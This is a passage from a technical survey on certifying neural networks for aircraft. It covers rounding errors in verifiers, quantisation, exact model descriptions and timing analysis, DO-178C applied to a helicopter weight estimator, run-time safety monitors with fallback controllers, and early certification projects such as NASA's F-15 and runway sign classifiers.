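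The dimmed images were deliberately borderline. CROWN, a verifier that uses relaxations, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones. Its overestimates of the network's possible outputs seemed to act as a safety margin against rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether engineers can rely on such a margin. The method under test certifies an image if the winning label's score leads every other score by more than a Lipschitz constant times the size of the permitted change. On three ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes smaller than about 0.000002. No certified test image failed for changes of the sizes researchers normally use.

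Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer, much like the extra neuron above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the method still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, a search found a permitted change that altered the program's label. The overestimates had covered the rounding errors in the ordinary networks only because those errors happened to be tiny, which the method never checks.

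Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers and found that none covered every way a computer might carry out a network's arithmetic. They also proved that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for the program if it follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This is hard to do on a graphics processor but more realistic on an aircraft computer that executes the same sequence of instructions every time.

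### Verifiers that account for rounding

Murray's remedy is to add a rounding allowance to the test:

lead of the winning score > L·ε + rounding allowance

L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact model and ε is the size of the permitted change. The allowance is an upper bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the permitted region. Increasing L would not replace the allowance, because rounding can make the program's output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

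The new check takes milliseconds per image and certifies nearly as many images as before on most of the networks. The main exception is a classifier of small colour photographs. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the Python program that performs the check has not been proved correct. The theory does not cover the sigmoid or tanh activation functions, whose code introduces additional rounding.

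Engineers could also give the C code to a general-purpose software verifier, which already models the computer's floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports a trial of eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to complete networks. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet practical.

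### Low-precision numbers

Quantisation stores weights and neuron outputs as small whole numbers, each standing for a multiple of a fixed step. Its rounding errors are far larger than those of 32-bit numbers.

Suppose a programmer stores the invented network's weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a step of 1/128. The weight −1 is stored exactly, as −128. The weight 1 would need 128, so the program cuts it off at 127, which stands for 0.992. If the program rounds nothing else, its output differs from the model's by at most about 0.03 anywhere in the square. The network still meets the requirement, but by a much smaller margin. A step of 1/64 would store both weights exactly but would be coarser for every other value.

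*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) automates this kind of calculation. The program computes a zonotope containing all the values each layer can produce, for both the original and the quantised network. It uses a single approximation to cover both the rounding and the clipping of each neuron's output. Subtracting one network's final zonotope from the other's gives a range that contains every possible difference between their outputs.

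The program was tested on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6-, 8- and 10-bit numbers. When each input could vary by 0.012 in either direction, the calculated range was 1.4 wide on average, compared with 8.5 for an older method. When each input could vary by 0.102, the range was 706 wide, compared with 435 for the older method.

Most of that growth comes from the analysis, not from quantisation. When inputs could vary by 0.074, the calculated range was the same to within 0.3% at 6, 8 and 10 bits, although real rounding errors shrink as bits are added. The likely cause is that the program follows the two networks separately. In the invented example, the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the quantised network's between 0 and 0.984. These ranges alone would allow a difference of 1, well above the 0.2 margin, even though the true difference never exceeds about 0.03.

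Smaller input regions give tighter results, but covering a network's whole input range takes many more of them. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs spans a range of 1, covering all combinations at the smallest region size tested takes about 150 million regions. At the reported 0.094 seconds per region, analyzing one network would take about 160 days of computing.

A developer can instead treat the quantised network as a new network and prove the requirements about it directly. This avoids having to bound its difference from the original network, but every proof has to be redone. The new proofs are no easier in principle, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), but adding whole numbers involves no rounding. As long as no total overflows, the order of the additions cannot affect the result, and the verifier and the aircraft can use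 exactly the same arithmetic.

### A model description with an exact meaning

Programmers need a document that specifies exactly what the code must compute. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, explains how to write one. The document lists the network's operations, the flow of data between them and the weights, and leaves out everything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. The draft standard for machine learning in aviation places this description between the training work and the software work.

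The team distinguishes four levels of exactness, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| 3 | The processor's registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule |

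A program that matches the training software at level 3 reproduces its answers bit for bit. Matching at a lower level takes less effort but allows larger differences.

ONNX, a widely supported file format for exchanging networks, provides roughly level 0. It records number formats but does not define what happens when a result is out of range. The team also always had to adjust the exported ONNX files before the code generators could use them.

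A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, according to Critical Software, an engineering company that is also a member. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, covers formal verification of some of the operations. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) object that few machine-learning developers use the stricter format. They add that fixing the algorithm for each operation rules out faster versions suited to particular processors.

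The closer the model's error is to its limit, the more exactly the program must reproduce the model's output. The 2025 study calculates the allowed difference for a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. The model's average error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, so the program's average error cannot exceed the limit if its output is never more than 0.017 from the model's. The team made a similar calculation for each performance measure and kept the smallest result, 0.008. They then compared several versions of the program with the model on 4,288 samples.

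| Number format | Largest difference from the model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit whole numbers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit whole numbers | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit whole numbers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit whole numbers | 0.03 | no |

The comparison tests only a sample of inputs, and the team leaves a proof for all inputs to future research. For the 32-bit program, the missing proof matters little unless the weights are unusual, because the largest observed difference is about 11,000 times smaller than the limit. With 14-bit numbers, the largest observed difference is only four times smaller than the limit, so the difference for an untested input could plausibly exceed it.

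This method suits networks that output a quantity. In networks that pick one option, as ACAS Xu does, rounding can change the choice when two options score almost equally. For these networks, the team proposes measuring how accuracy falls as the permitted difference grows. This protects overall accuracy but does not guarantee that the answer stays the same in any particular encounter.

### Code with a predictable running time

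Aircraft software must also always finish on time, so engineers need its worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the program can take on a given processor. ACETONE, a code generator from ONERA, makes this limit easier to calculate by turning each layer of the model description into its own piece of C code, with fixed-length loops and memory reserved in advance. Because each layer has its own code, a reviewer can also trace each piece to the operation it implements.

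A separate tool, OTAWA, then calculates the time limit from the compiled program and a description of the processor. It does not run the program, so the result does not depend on which inputs a tester tries. The calculation is difficult partly because fetching a number takes much longer when it is not in the cache, a small fast memory. A doctoral thesis announced by ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace university, gives a formal method for counting these cache misses in neural-network code.

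*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends the generator to split a network across several processor cores. For an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, using four cores cut the calculated limit on running time from 29.0 to 26.8 billion processor cycles, only 8%. Two large layers near the start take 83% of the time, and the method could not split them.

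OTAWA does not support the four-core chip on which the team ran the code, so they calculated the limits for a different ARM chip. The calculation and the measurements both showed a gain of 8%, but the calculated limit does not bound the program's running time on the four-core chip. The team also did not study in detail the delays that occur when several cores use the shared memory at once, and assumed a safety margin for them instead. A developer seeking approval would need a timing analysis for the actual processor.

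### The model as the requirement for the code

Once the model description is exact, DO-178C applies to the code with little change. In their 2026 paper, Valot and colleagues show this for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff. Helicopters have no sensor for this weight, and operators currently use a pessimistic estimate. The network takes 14 flight measurements at 25 moments over about 12 seconds. The team assumes design assurance level C.

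1. The requirements for the network, such as an average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, become the high-level requirements in DO-178C.
2. Engineers draw the network's algorithm in SCADE, a modelling tool for safety-critical software. Its code generator is qualified for this use, so they do not have to test the generated functions one by one.
3. The weights go into a separate file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. The computer verifies a checksum of the file when it starts up.
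4. Engineers test the finished program on the aircraft's type of processor against the high-level requirements and the model.

The original network was not suitable for this process because it passes some of its results back into itself, and with ReLU those results could grow without limit. The team replaced the ReLU and sigmoid functions inside the loop with one that limits every value to between 0 and 1. They then used interval arithmetic to show that no intermediate result could overflow. The change produced a different model, which may need more training to recover its accuracy.

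The team required the program's answers to match the model's bit for bit. They built nine versions for two processors, using different compilers and number formats, and eight matched on all the test data. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. When they switched this off, the ninth version matched too. The merged instruction is usually more accurate, so requiring bit-for-bit equality can reject a safe program. However, the result is easy to judge, and nobody has to calculate a margin.

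The 16-bit integer versions also matched. The team presumably compared them with a 16-bit version of the model, since 16-bit numbers gave slightly different answers from the 32-bit model in the 2025 study. If so, the accuracy tests also have to use the 16-bit model. The team measured running times against a one-millisecond limit but left the calculation of the worst-case running time to a full development project.

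If the weights are in their own file, the developer can retrain the network without changing the code. This is safe only if the code works with any weights it might receive, so the team sets a maximum for the total size of the weights in each layer and checks every new file against it. The evidence about the code then remains valid after retraining, and only the evidence about the model has to be renewed.

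## Monitors and fallback systems in flight

All the evidence described so far comes from work done before the aircraft flies, and for a network that reads camera images, it leaves gaps that nobody yet knows how to close. One proposal is to accept these gaps and add a simpler program, which engineers can verify by conventional means, that checks for problems in flight and switches control to a backup. Unlike a safety net, which stores corrections for known errors, this arrangement is meant to handle errors that engineers have not found.

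Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its classic form, the simplex architecture, switches between two controllers. The idea is older than learned controllers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex, highly optimised flight controller alongside a second controller that is based on the 747's control laws and keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. F-16 fighters carry Auto GCAS, a system with no neural network that predicts collisions with the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

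The backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not match the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to simplex designs.

### Monitor, switch and backup

The main aviation standard for such designs is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269. Some of its drafters explain it in a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, *ASTM F3269*. The standard surrounds the network, or any other function that is hard to certify, with four parts:

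1. The input manager checks sensor data for consistency before the other parts use it.
2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, or the network's output, with a trigger threshold that lies inside the real safety limit.
3. The switch passes on the network's command until the monitor triggers, and then the backup's.
4. The backup, which the standard calls the recovery function, keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

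The monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect, so all three have to meet level A if a failure of the function could be catastrophic. The developer also has to show that, at every operating point where the network may be in control, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some backup can recover. Where either is missing, the developer has to build one or prohibit use of the network there.

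Designers must also decide whether the network can regain control after the backup takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional simplex design. F3269 allows the network to regain control, but a poorly designed rule for this can cause chattering, in which the system switches rapidly between the two controllers.

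### The time needed to recover

Suppose a learned controller must keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude, and the backup is an ordinary autopilot that pulls up with a net upward acceleration a of 10 metres per second squared. If the aircraft is descending at a speed v of 50 metres per second, the autopilot needs 5 seconds to stop the descent, and the aircraft loses v²/(2a) = 125 metres in that time. The monitor must therefore switch to the autopilot while the aircraft is still at least 125 metres above the minimum altitude.

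The monitor's own delay adds to this. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, prove a timing rule for monitors that observe the system every ε seconds. If recovery takes h seconds, each check must look ahead by h + 2ε and finish within ε. One ε covers the time spent calculating, and the other covers the wait for the next result. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor in the example has to look 5.2 seconds ahead, and the aircraft loses another 10 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds. The switching rule is therefore

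switch when height above the floor ≤ v²/(2a) + 2·ε·v

which gives 135 metres at this speed and 520 metres at twice the speed. A real rule would add allowances for sensor error and for the network steepening the descent in the meantime.

An F-16 has flown with a more general version of this calculation, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). A program repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a backup manoeuvre began at once. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the path ends in a region known to be safe. As the margin shrinks, the program gradually blends the backup's command into the pilot's instead of switching abruptly.

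The team tested the program in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. It kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. If the scenarios were random trials, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, so the safety argument rests mainly on the mathematics and on how well the model predicts the aircraft's motion. The program supervised a human pilot in these flights, but its calculation does not depend on who or what produces the commands. A network might still approach the limits in ways that a pilot would not.

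### Trials with neural networks

Collins Aerospace put monitors around a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating the position of the centre line from camera images. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional monitors that estimate the same position. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the painted line by ordinary image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The system relies on whichever monitor currently has the highest confidence. The system also predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

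The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, on morning images only, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer presents individual runs and gives no failure rate, so the trial shows that the design can work, but not how often.

The same approach has been harder to complete in the air, where an aircraft cannot stop. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network for Boeing that plans a route around another aircraft. In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. They concluded that a 2% failure rate requires an added safety layer. An external monitor can compare the aircraft's actual path with the planned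 one and either request a new plan or switch to a backup.

In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. No backup could have prevented those conflicts at that point, so only an earlier warning could protect against them.

Boeing demonstrated its network on a Cessna 208 in 2021, but Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows the system Collins built for the same task. The network and a conventional planner each propose a route, and a selector predicts whether each route keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Collins also ran the system with a deliberately defective network. Formal verification of Boeing's network found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Designers can use such a proof to identify where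 the backup will have to take over.

### A landing camera that estimates its own error

The taxiing and collision-avoidance monitors had other sources for the aircraft's position. When the camera is the main source, one option is to train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues did this for a network that finds the four corners of a runway. They trained it on 10,093 images and validated it on 1,261 from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, after cropping each image around the runway.

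For each corner coordinate, the network returns a position and a standard deviation σ, its estimate of the typical error. The training loss for one coordinate is, apart from constants,

loss = ½·(error/σ)² + ln σ

The loss is high when σ is small and the error is large, and the second term raises the loss when σ is larger than necessary, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the real size of the errors. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network.

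The team checked the calibration by comparing the predicted ranges with how often the true corners fell inside them. The match was close, but the network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest widening every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They calibrated on images from the same dataset, so the check provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. They warn that a network can be both confident and badly wrong in such conditions.

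They therefore added a check that uses the known dimensions of the runway, adapted from a method for detecting faulty satellite signals:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear in the image from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its σ, square the results and add them up, with a correction for the fitting.
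4. Reject the estimate if the total is too large.

Four corners give eight coordinates. Position and orientation use six, leaving two for the check. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the probability that the total exceeds a threshold t by chance is e^(−t/2). Setting t at 27.6 gives one false alarm in a million images, or about one every nine hours at 30 images a second. If the actual standard deviation is 20% larger than σ, however, the rate rises to about 1 in 15,000 images, or one every eight minutes. Increasing σ to match removes the extra alarms but makes the check less sensitive to real faults.

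To test fault detection, the team repeated the calculation as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, an error they had seen it make. The totals for these simulated faults were clearly separate from the normal ones. The team tested only one error size and reported neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Smaller errors would be harder to detect.

The check can also miss a large error if the corners are all wrong in the same way. For example, if the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, some aircraft position would fit all four perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

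### Inputs outside the operational design domain

The aircraft also needs to detect when it has left the ODD, because the statistical evidence about the network does not apply there. Ordinary sensors and a few comparisons can easily check limits on altitude, speed, distance to the runway and time of day. Dust on the lens or an unusual runway surface appears only in the image, so the monitor has to detect it by measuring statistically how far the image differs from the training data.

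A detector that learns from the training data can misjudge whether a runway is within the ODD. It will flag a snow-covered runway that the ODD permits if the developers never photographed one, and it will accept a forbidden runway that looks just like a permitted one.

In the taxiing trial, a detector of this kind checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. Cofer used it only to help the system recover from a temporary slow or halt command. The other monitors still checked the aircraft's position, so safety did not depend on the detector alone. Cofer does not report its miss or false-alarm rate.

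The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both matter because unusual inputs are rare. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary approaches. Out of 100,000 approaches, it catches 95 of the 100 outside the ODD, misses 5, and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms are false. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the approaches outside the ODD.

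The miss rate is also hard to measure. Engineers need about 300 independent examples without a miss to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of unusual inputs, by the rule of three from the section on statistics. They can collect examples only of conditions they have thought of, but the detector is also supposed to catch unforeseen ones.

### Whether a monitor reduces what the network must show

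The effect of a monitor on safety depends on four quantities:

P(unsafe) ≈ p·m + s·b

Here p is how often the network makes a dangerous error, m is the share of those errors that the monitor misses, s is how often the system switches to the backup, and b is how often the backup then fails. If p is Boeing's 2% failure rate and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, the first term is 2 in 100,000 encounters. If the monitor also switches needlessly in 5% of encounters, and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, the needless switches alone add 5 in 100,000, which is more than the missed errors.

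Designers try to keep monitors and fallback systems from intervening without cause. Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have. The taxiing system can command the aircraft to slow down, which gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

A monitor that watches the aircraft's height or position can have a value of m close to zero whatever is wrong with the network, because the physics of the aircraft determines when to switch. The developer then needs to know little about the network except how often it will trigger the backup. But if a monitor judges the network's perception and low sun blinds the camera they share, m could be close to 1 exactly when the network fails. Estimating m then requires evidence about how the network fails, which the monitor was supposed to replace.

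Nagarajan and colleagues note that developers can also claim partial credit for assurance work on the network itself. Regulators will not lower a network's assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system, as a later section explains.

The backup also needs evidence that it is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks in flight, so even the backup can be a neural network. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method makes a backup easier to supply, but the safety argument then depends on the in-flight checks and the model of the aircraft's motion.

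### Whether monitors can serve every application

AVSI began its study by asking whether simplex monitors can work for all machine-learning applications, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot. In the study's full report, *AFE 87 Final Report*, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) concluded that such monitors could maintain adequate safety if the system can detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough.

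Monitors can help if they can check the requirement in flight, but the report's example shows how demanding that condition is. If a network must classify 93% of images correctly, no monitor can check this, because it has no correct answers to compare with the network's. Taking a vote among several networks does not solve the problem, because they may not fail independently. A monitor could instead check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from every object, using the positions that other aircraft broadcast. This works only for aircraft that broadcast, so the system needs a second detector for other obstacles the network fails to see.

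Redman and colleagues say that a monitor of the whole system is effective only if ordinary avionics inputs and outputs are enough to perform the function. In that case, the network improves efficiency or accuracy, and the conventional system can always take over. But many proposed networks are attractive because no conventional system can do their job. For these, they suggest a monitor that observes the network's internal data and compares it with a reference model or earlier recordings. Checking every step slows the system down, while checking in the background delays detection. Cofer likewise questions whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network.

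The backup may also be safe only for part of a flight. A camera-guided aircraft that loses sight of the runway at 1,000 feet can climb away and try again, but it still has to land, and the same low sun or snow may be present on the next approach. Redman and colleagues require developers to show that the reduced capability is sufficient in every anticipated situation. For an aircraft with no pilot and no other landing aid, meeting that requirement means building a second landing system that does not depend on the network.

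## Certification projects and flight trials

Few neural networks have been presented to a civil aviation authority, all of them for modest tasks. The table lists the main projects, two of which were run only on a desktop computer.

| Project | What the network does | Level | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA F-15 | supplies data to a flight controller that adapts to damage | Class B, NASA's grade for experimental vehicles | frozen network flown; learning network due for flight tests in 2002 |
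| Runway sign classifier, advisory version | finds airport signs so that a system can read them aloud | DAL D | desktop study |
| Runway sign classifier, warning version | finds signs so that a system can warn the crew or brake | DAL C | desktop study |
| Collins recommended cruise level | suggests an altitude to the pilot | DAL D | means of compliance agreed with the FAA |
| PilotEye | spots other aircraft with cameras | DAL C | under FAA and EASA review in October 2025 |

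### NASA's adaptive flight control on an F-15

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) counts at least ten aircraft that suffered major flight control failures in the preceding 30 years, with more than 1,100 deaths. NASA, Boeing and two research partners wanted a controller that could learn how a damaged aircraft responds and keep it flyable. Their test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with extra control surfaces, movable engine nozzles and digital flight controls.

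A controller of this kind relies on stability derivatives. Each is a number that describes how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes with one quantity, such as the rudder angle. Damage changes these numbers, so the system keeps correcting them:

1. A pre-trained network with frozen weights gives the derivatives of the undamaged aircraft, based on wind-tunnel data.
2. A separate program estimates the actual derivatives from sensor readings in flight.
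3. A second network, which learns in flight, works out a correction from the difference.
4. The controller uses the corrected derivatives to recalculate its settings ten times a second.

The pre-trained network had already flown when NASA wrote the guidance, but only in a limited range of conditions that excluded landing. The guidance's sample specification describes it as a group of small tanh networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on 34 sets of data with three to five inputs each. The specification covers altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. Ordinary code clips each input to the trained range to prevent the network from extrapolating. At Mach 1.8, the network would therefore receive 1.6, and the controller would get derivatives for that lower speed.

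The engineers had to test the networks on data they had not used for training, covering the full range of every input. No derivative could be wrong by more than 15%, and the average error had to stay below 5%. They also had to vary all eight inputs around two flight conditions to simulate sensor errors, for example by changing the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees either way. They then had to double and halve three of the most important derivatives and show that the aircraft still handled acceptably.

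Doubling a derivative is a 100% error, nearly seven times the largest the specification allows, so the safety case had a wide margin for network errors, at least in those three derivatives. This is more convincing than the accuracy figures alone because it relates the permitted error to its effect on the aircraft.

The specification also has a gap that would matter in a civil project. Some of the networks had large errors or grew too big, so the engineers reduced the range of conditions those networks covered, but according to the specification, no data exists on which ones were changed. Without that record, nobody can say exactly where the test results apply.

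### The network that learns in flight

Mackall and colleagues give much less advice on the learning network, because NASA was still researching how to verify it. Among other things, they recommend a Lyapunov proof, a standard way to show that a process settles. An engineer looks for a quantity that is zero at the right answer, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

In a simple invented case, the learning error is e, and each update changes it to (1 − g)·e, where g is the learning rate. Taking V = e² gives

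change in V = ((1 − g)² − 1)·e²

which is negative whenever g lies between 0 and 2. At g = 0.5 the error halves with each update. At g = 2.5 it changes sign and grows by half each time, so the controller becomes less accurate the longer it learns.

Choosing a learning rate is a problem for real systems too. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a developer has to prove that learning reaches the right values, does so quickly enough, and stays stable. To be useful on an aircraft, learning may have to succeed within a few seconds. A high learning rate speeds up learning but can make it unstable.

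A controller's learning can also go wrong while the aircraft is flying well, because the commands then hardly change and most of the remaining variation in the sensor readings is noise. The algorithm may fit the noise and lose what it had learned. Engineers can stop the learning at such times or add small deliberate variations to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that both remedies are hard to verify.

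They also reject the idea that such software is random, since it behaves identically given the same inputs and starting values. In practice, however, a crew may switch the learning on, or the computer may restart, at any point in a flight, and the starting values then differ from those in the tests.

### The FAA-published study of adaptive systems

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, examined how far DO-178 could apply to adaptive controllers. NASA and Honeywell did the work, and the FAA published it with a notice that it is not FAA policy. The Honeywell team went through the standard's objectives for an example flight controller that learns in flight, asking why each would be harder to satisfy than for conventional software.

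The main finding is that no test programme can check the requirements for every value of the learned parameters, such as a network's weights, because these can take infinitely many values even within a limited range. Testers also cannot easily work out the correct result of a test, because it depends on what the system has learned so far.

The table gives their reasons for the hardest objectives. The last column, based on earlier sections, adds how the difficulty changes for a frozen feedforward network.

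| Objective | Difficulty when the system learns in flight | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Break requirements down into detailed ones | behaviour varies with the aircraft's flight history | still hard, because single weights match no requirement |
| Trace the code and rule out unintended functions | tracing cannot show that all the behaviour is intended | still hard, for the same reason |
| Predict the correct test results | they depend on what the system has learned | possible wherever engineers know the right answer |
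| Test normal and abnormal inputs | tests have to cover every learned state as well | one state to test, but often too many inputs |
| Measure structural coverage | it does not show which learned states the tests covered | still uninformative, since one input can run all the code |
| Find the worst-case running time and memory use | they can depend on the learned state | much easier, because the calculation hardly varies |

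Wilkinson and colleagues call these objectives difficult but do not call any of them impossible. Several other objectives looked no harder to meet than usual, including loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, following coding standards and keeping programs separate from one another. The team ran short of resources and did not finish the analysis.

The FAA decided to start with networks whose weights are frozen. This avoids the problems that come from changing weights, but requirements, tracing and coverage remain difficult.

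The team concluded that testing probably cannot be the main basis for certifying a learning system. They recommended using mathematical models to prove properties such as stability, and designing the system so that the proofs are manageable. The system would limit each learned parameter to a known range, start learning only under defined conditions, and return to a safe mode if a parameter leaves its range. It would also ignore very small inputs to avoid learning from the noise that Jacklin and colleagues describe.

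Wilkinson and colleagues believe this approach fits within the existing rules, but it needs two techniques that did not exist at the time: a way to group the learned states into a manageable number of classes, and a counterpart to structural coverage that shows how many of those states the evidence covers. They also recommend trying the whole method on a real controller, up to and including flight tests.

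### A runway sign reader at level D

Researchers at NASA and the Technical University of Munich instead looked for an application that existing standards already allow. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that a frozen network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D.

The argument depends on training the network during system design. Engineers then hand the finished model to the software team, who treat it as their low-level requirements. A DO-178C supplement on model-based development describes a similar arrangement for ordinary design models. The inability to trace the weights to higher requirements does not matter at level D, because the standard's objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage apply only at level C and above.

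The team also decided against storing the weights as a parameter data item. It thought the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which it considered impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues did store their network's weights this way for a helicopter weight estimator, so developers do not yet agree on how to classify the weights.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, applied the method to a hypothetical system that detects airport signs through a forward-facing camera. A level D version reads the signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them. A level C version warns the crew, then brakes if they do not react. A version that steers an aircraft with no pilot would need level A or B.

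The team ran YOLOv2, a widely used object-detection network, on images of 128 by 128 pixels. The main requirement was to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, with the right type and a box that overlaps the true one by more than half. The team generated most of the images from flight-simulator scenes of four US airports and kept 500, with 30% reserved for testing. About 50 more came from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

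That score is weak evidence of how the network would perform at real airports. The team shuffled the simulated images before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same airports. It also studied the network's failures on the test images, corrected the data and retrained until the network passed, which inflates the final score. Showing a 95% success rate with 95% confidence would take 59 independent real images without a failure, so 50 would not be enough even if the network got them all right. The team says it meant the small set of real images to demonstrate the concept.

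Their compliance table lists 11 development and verification objectives. They worked through eight, mostly by reviewing the requirements and images and by running the tests on an ordinary PC. They set aside the other three, which concern software architecture, loading the program and compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because conventional methods apply.

In this scheme, the training images count as part of the high-level requirements, and the team reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. AVSI's objection that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification therefore still applies. The study shows that a network can satisfy the level D objectives, but this is partly because level D demands little.

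### Two networks and a monitor for level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues dealt with the extra objectives at level C by changing the design. They added a second network and a monitor that compares the two and marks the output as invalid if they disagree. They argue that each network then needs only level D, while the whole system meets level C.

The argument works only if the networks rarely make the same mistake, so the team made them as different as possible:

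- The first is YOLOv2 with a 19-layer core, and the second is Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer core, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.
- The training images came from two different flight simulators.
- Different people built the networks, in different programming languages.
- The requirements also call for different hardware for each network.

The monitor checks that both networks report the same type of sign and that their boxes overlap. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover and accepts a ratio of 0.32 or more, so two boxes of the same size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team set this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not based on how many errors the monitor would catch.

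They chose the threshold from the spread of overlap values on test images, and reported a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Overlap lies between 0 and 1, so with that mean its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.47, and at least one of the figures must be wrong.

Comparing the two networks' outputs protects better against a misread sign than a missed one. If one network misses a "No Entry" sign, the monitor blocks the other network's correct detection, and the crew may learn only that the output is invalid. If both networks miss the sign, their outputs match and the crew gets no warning.

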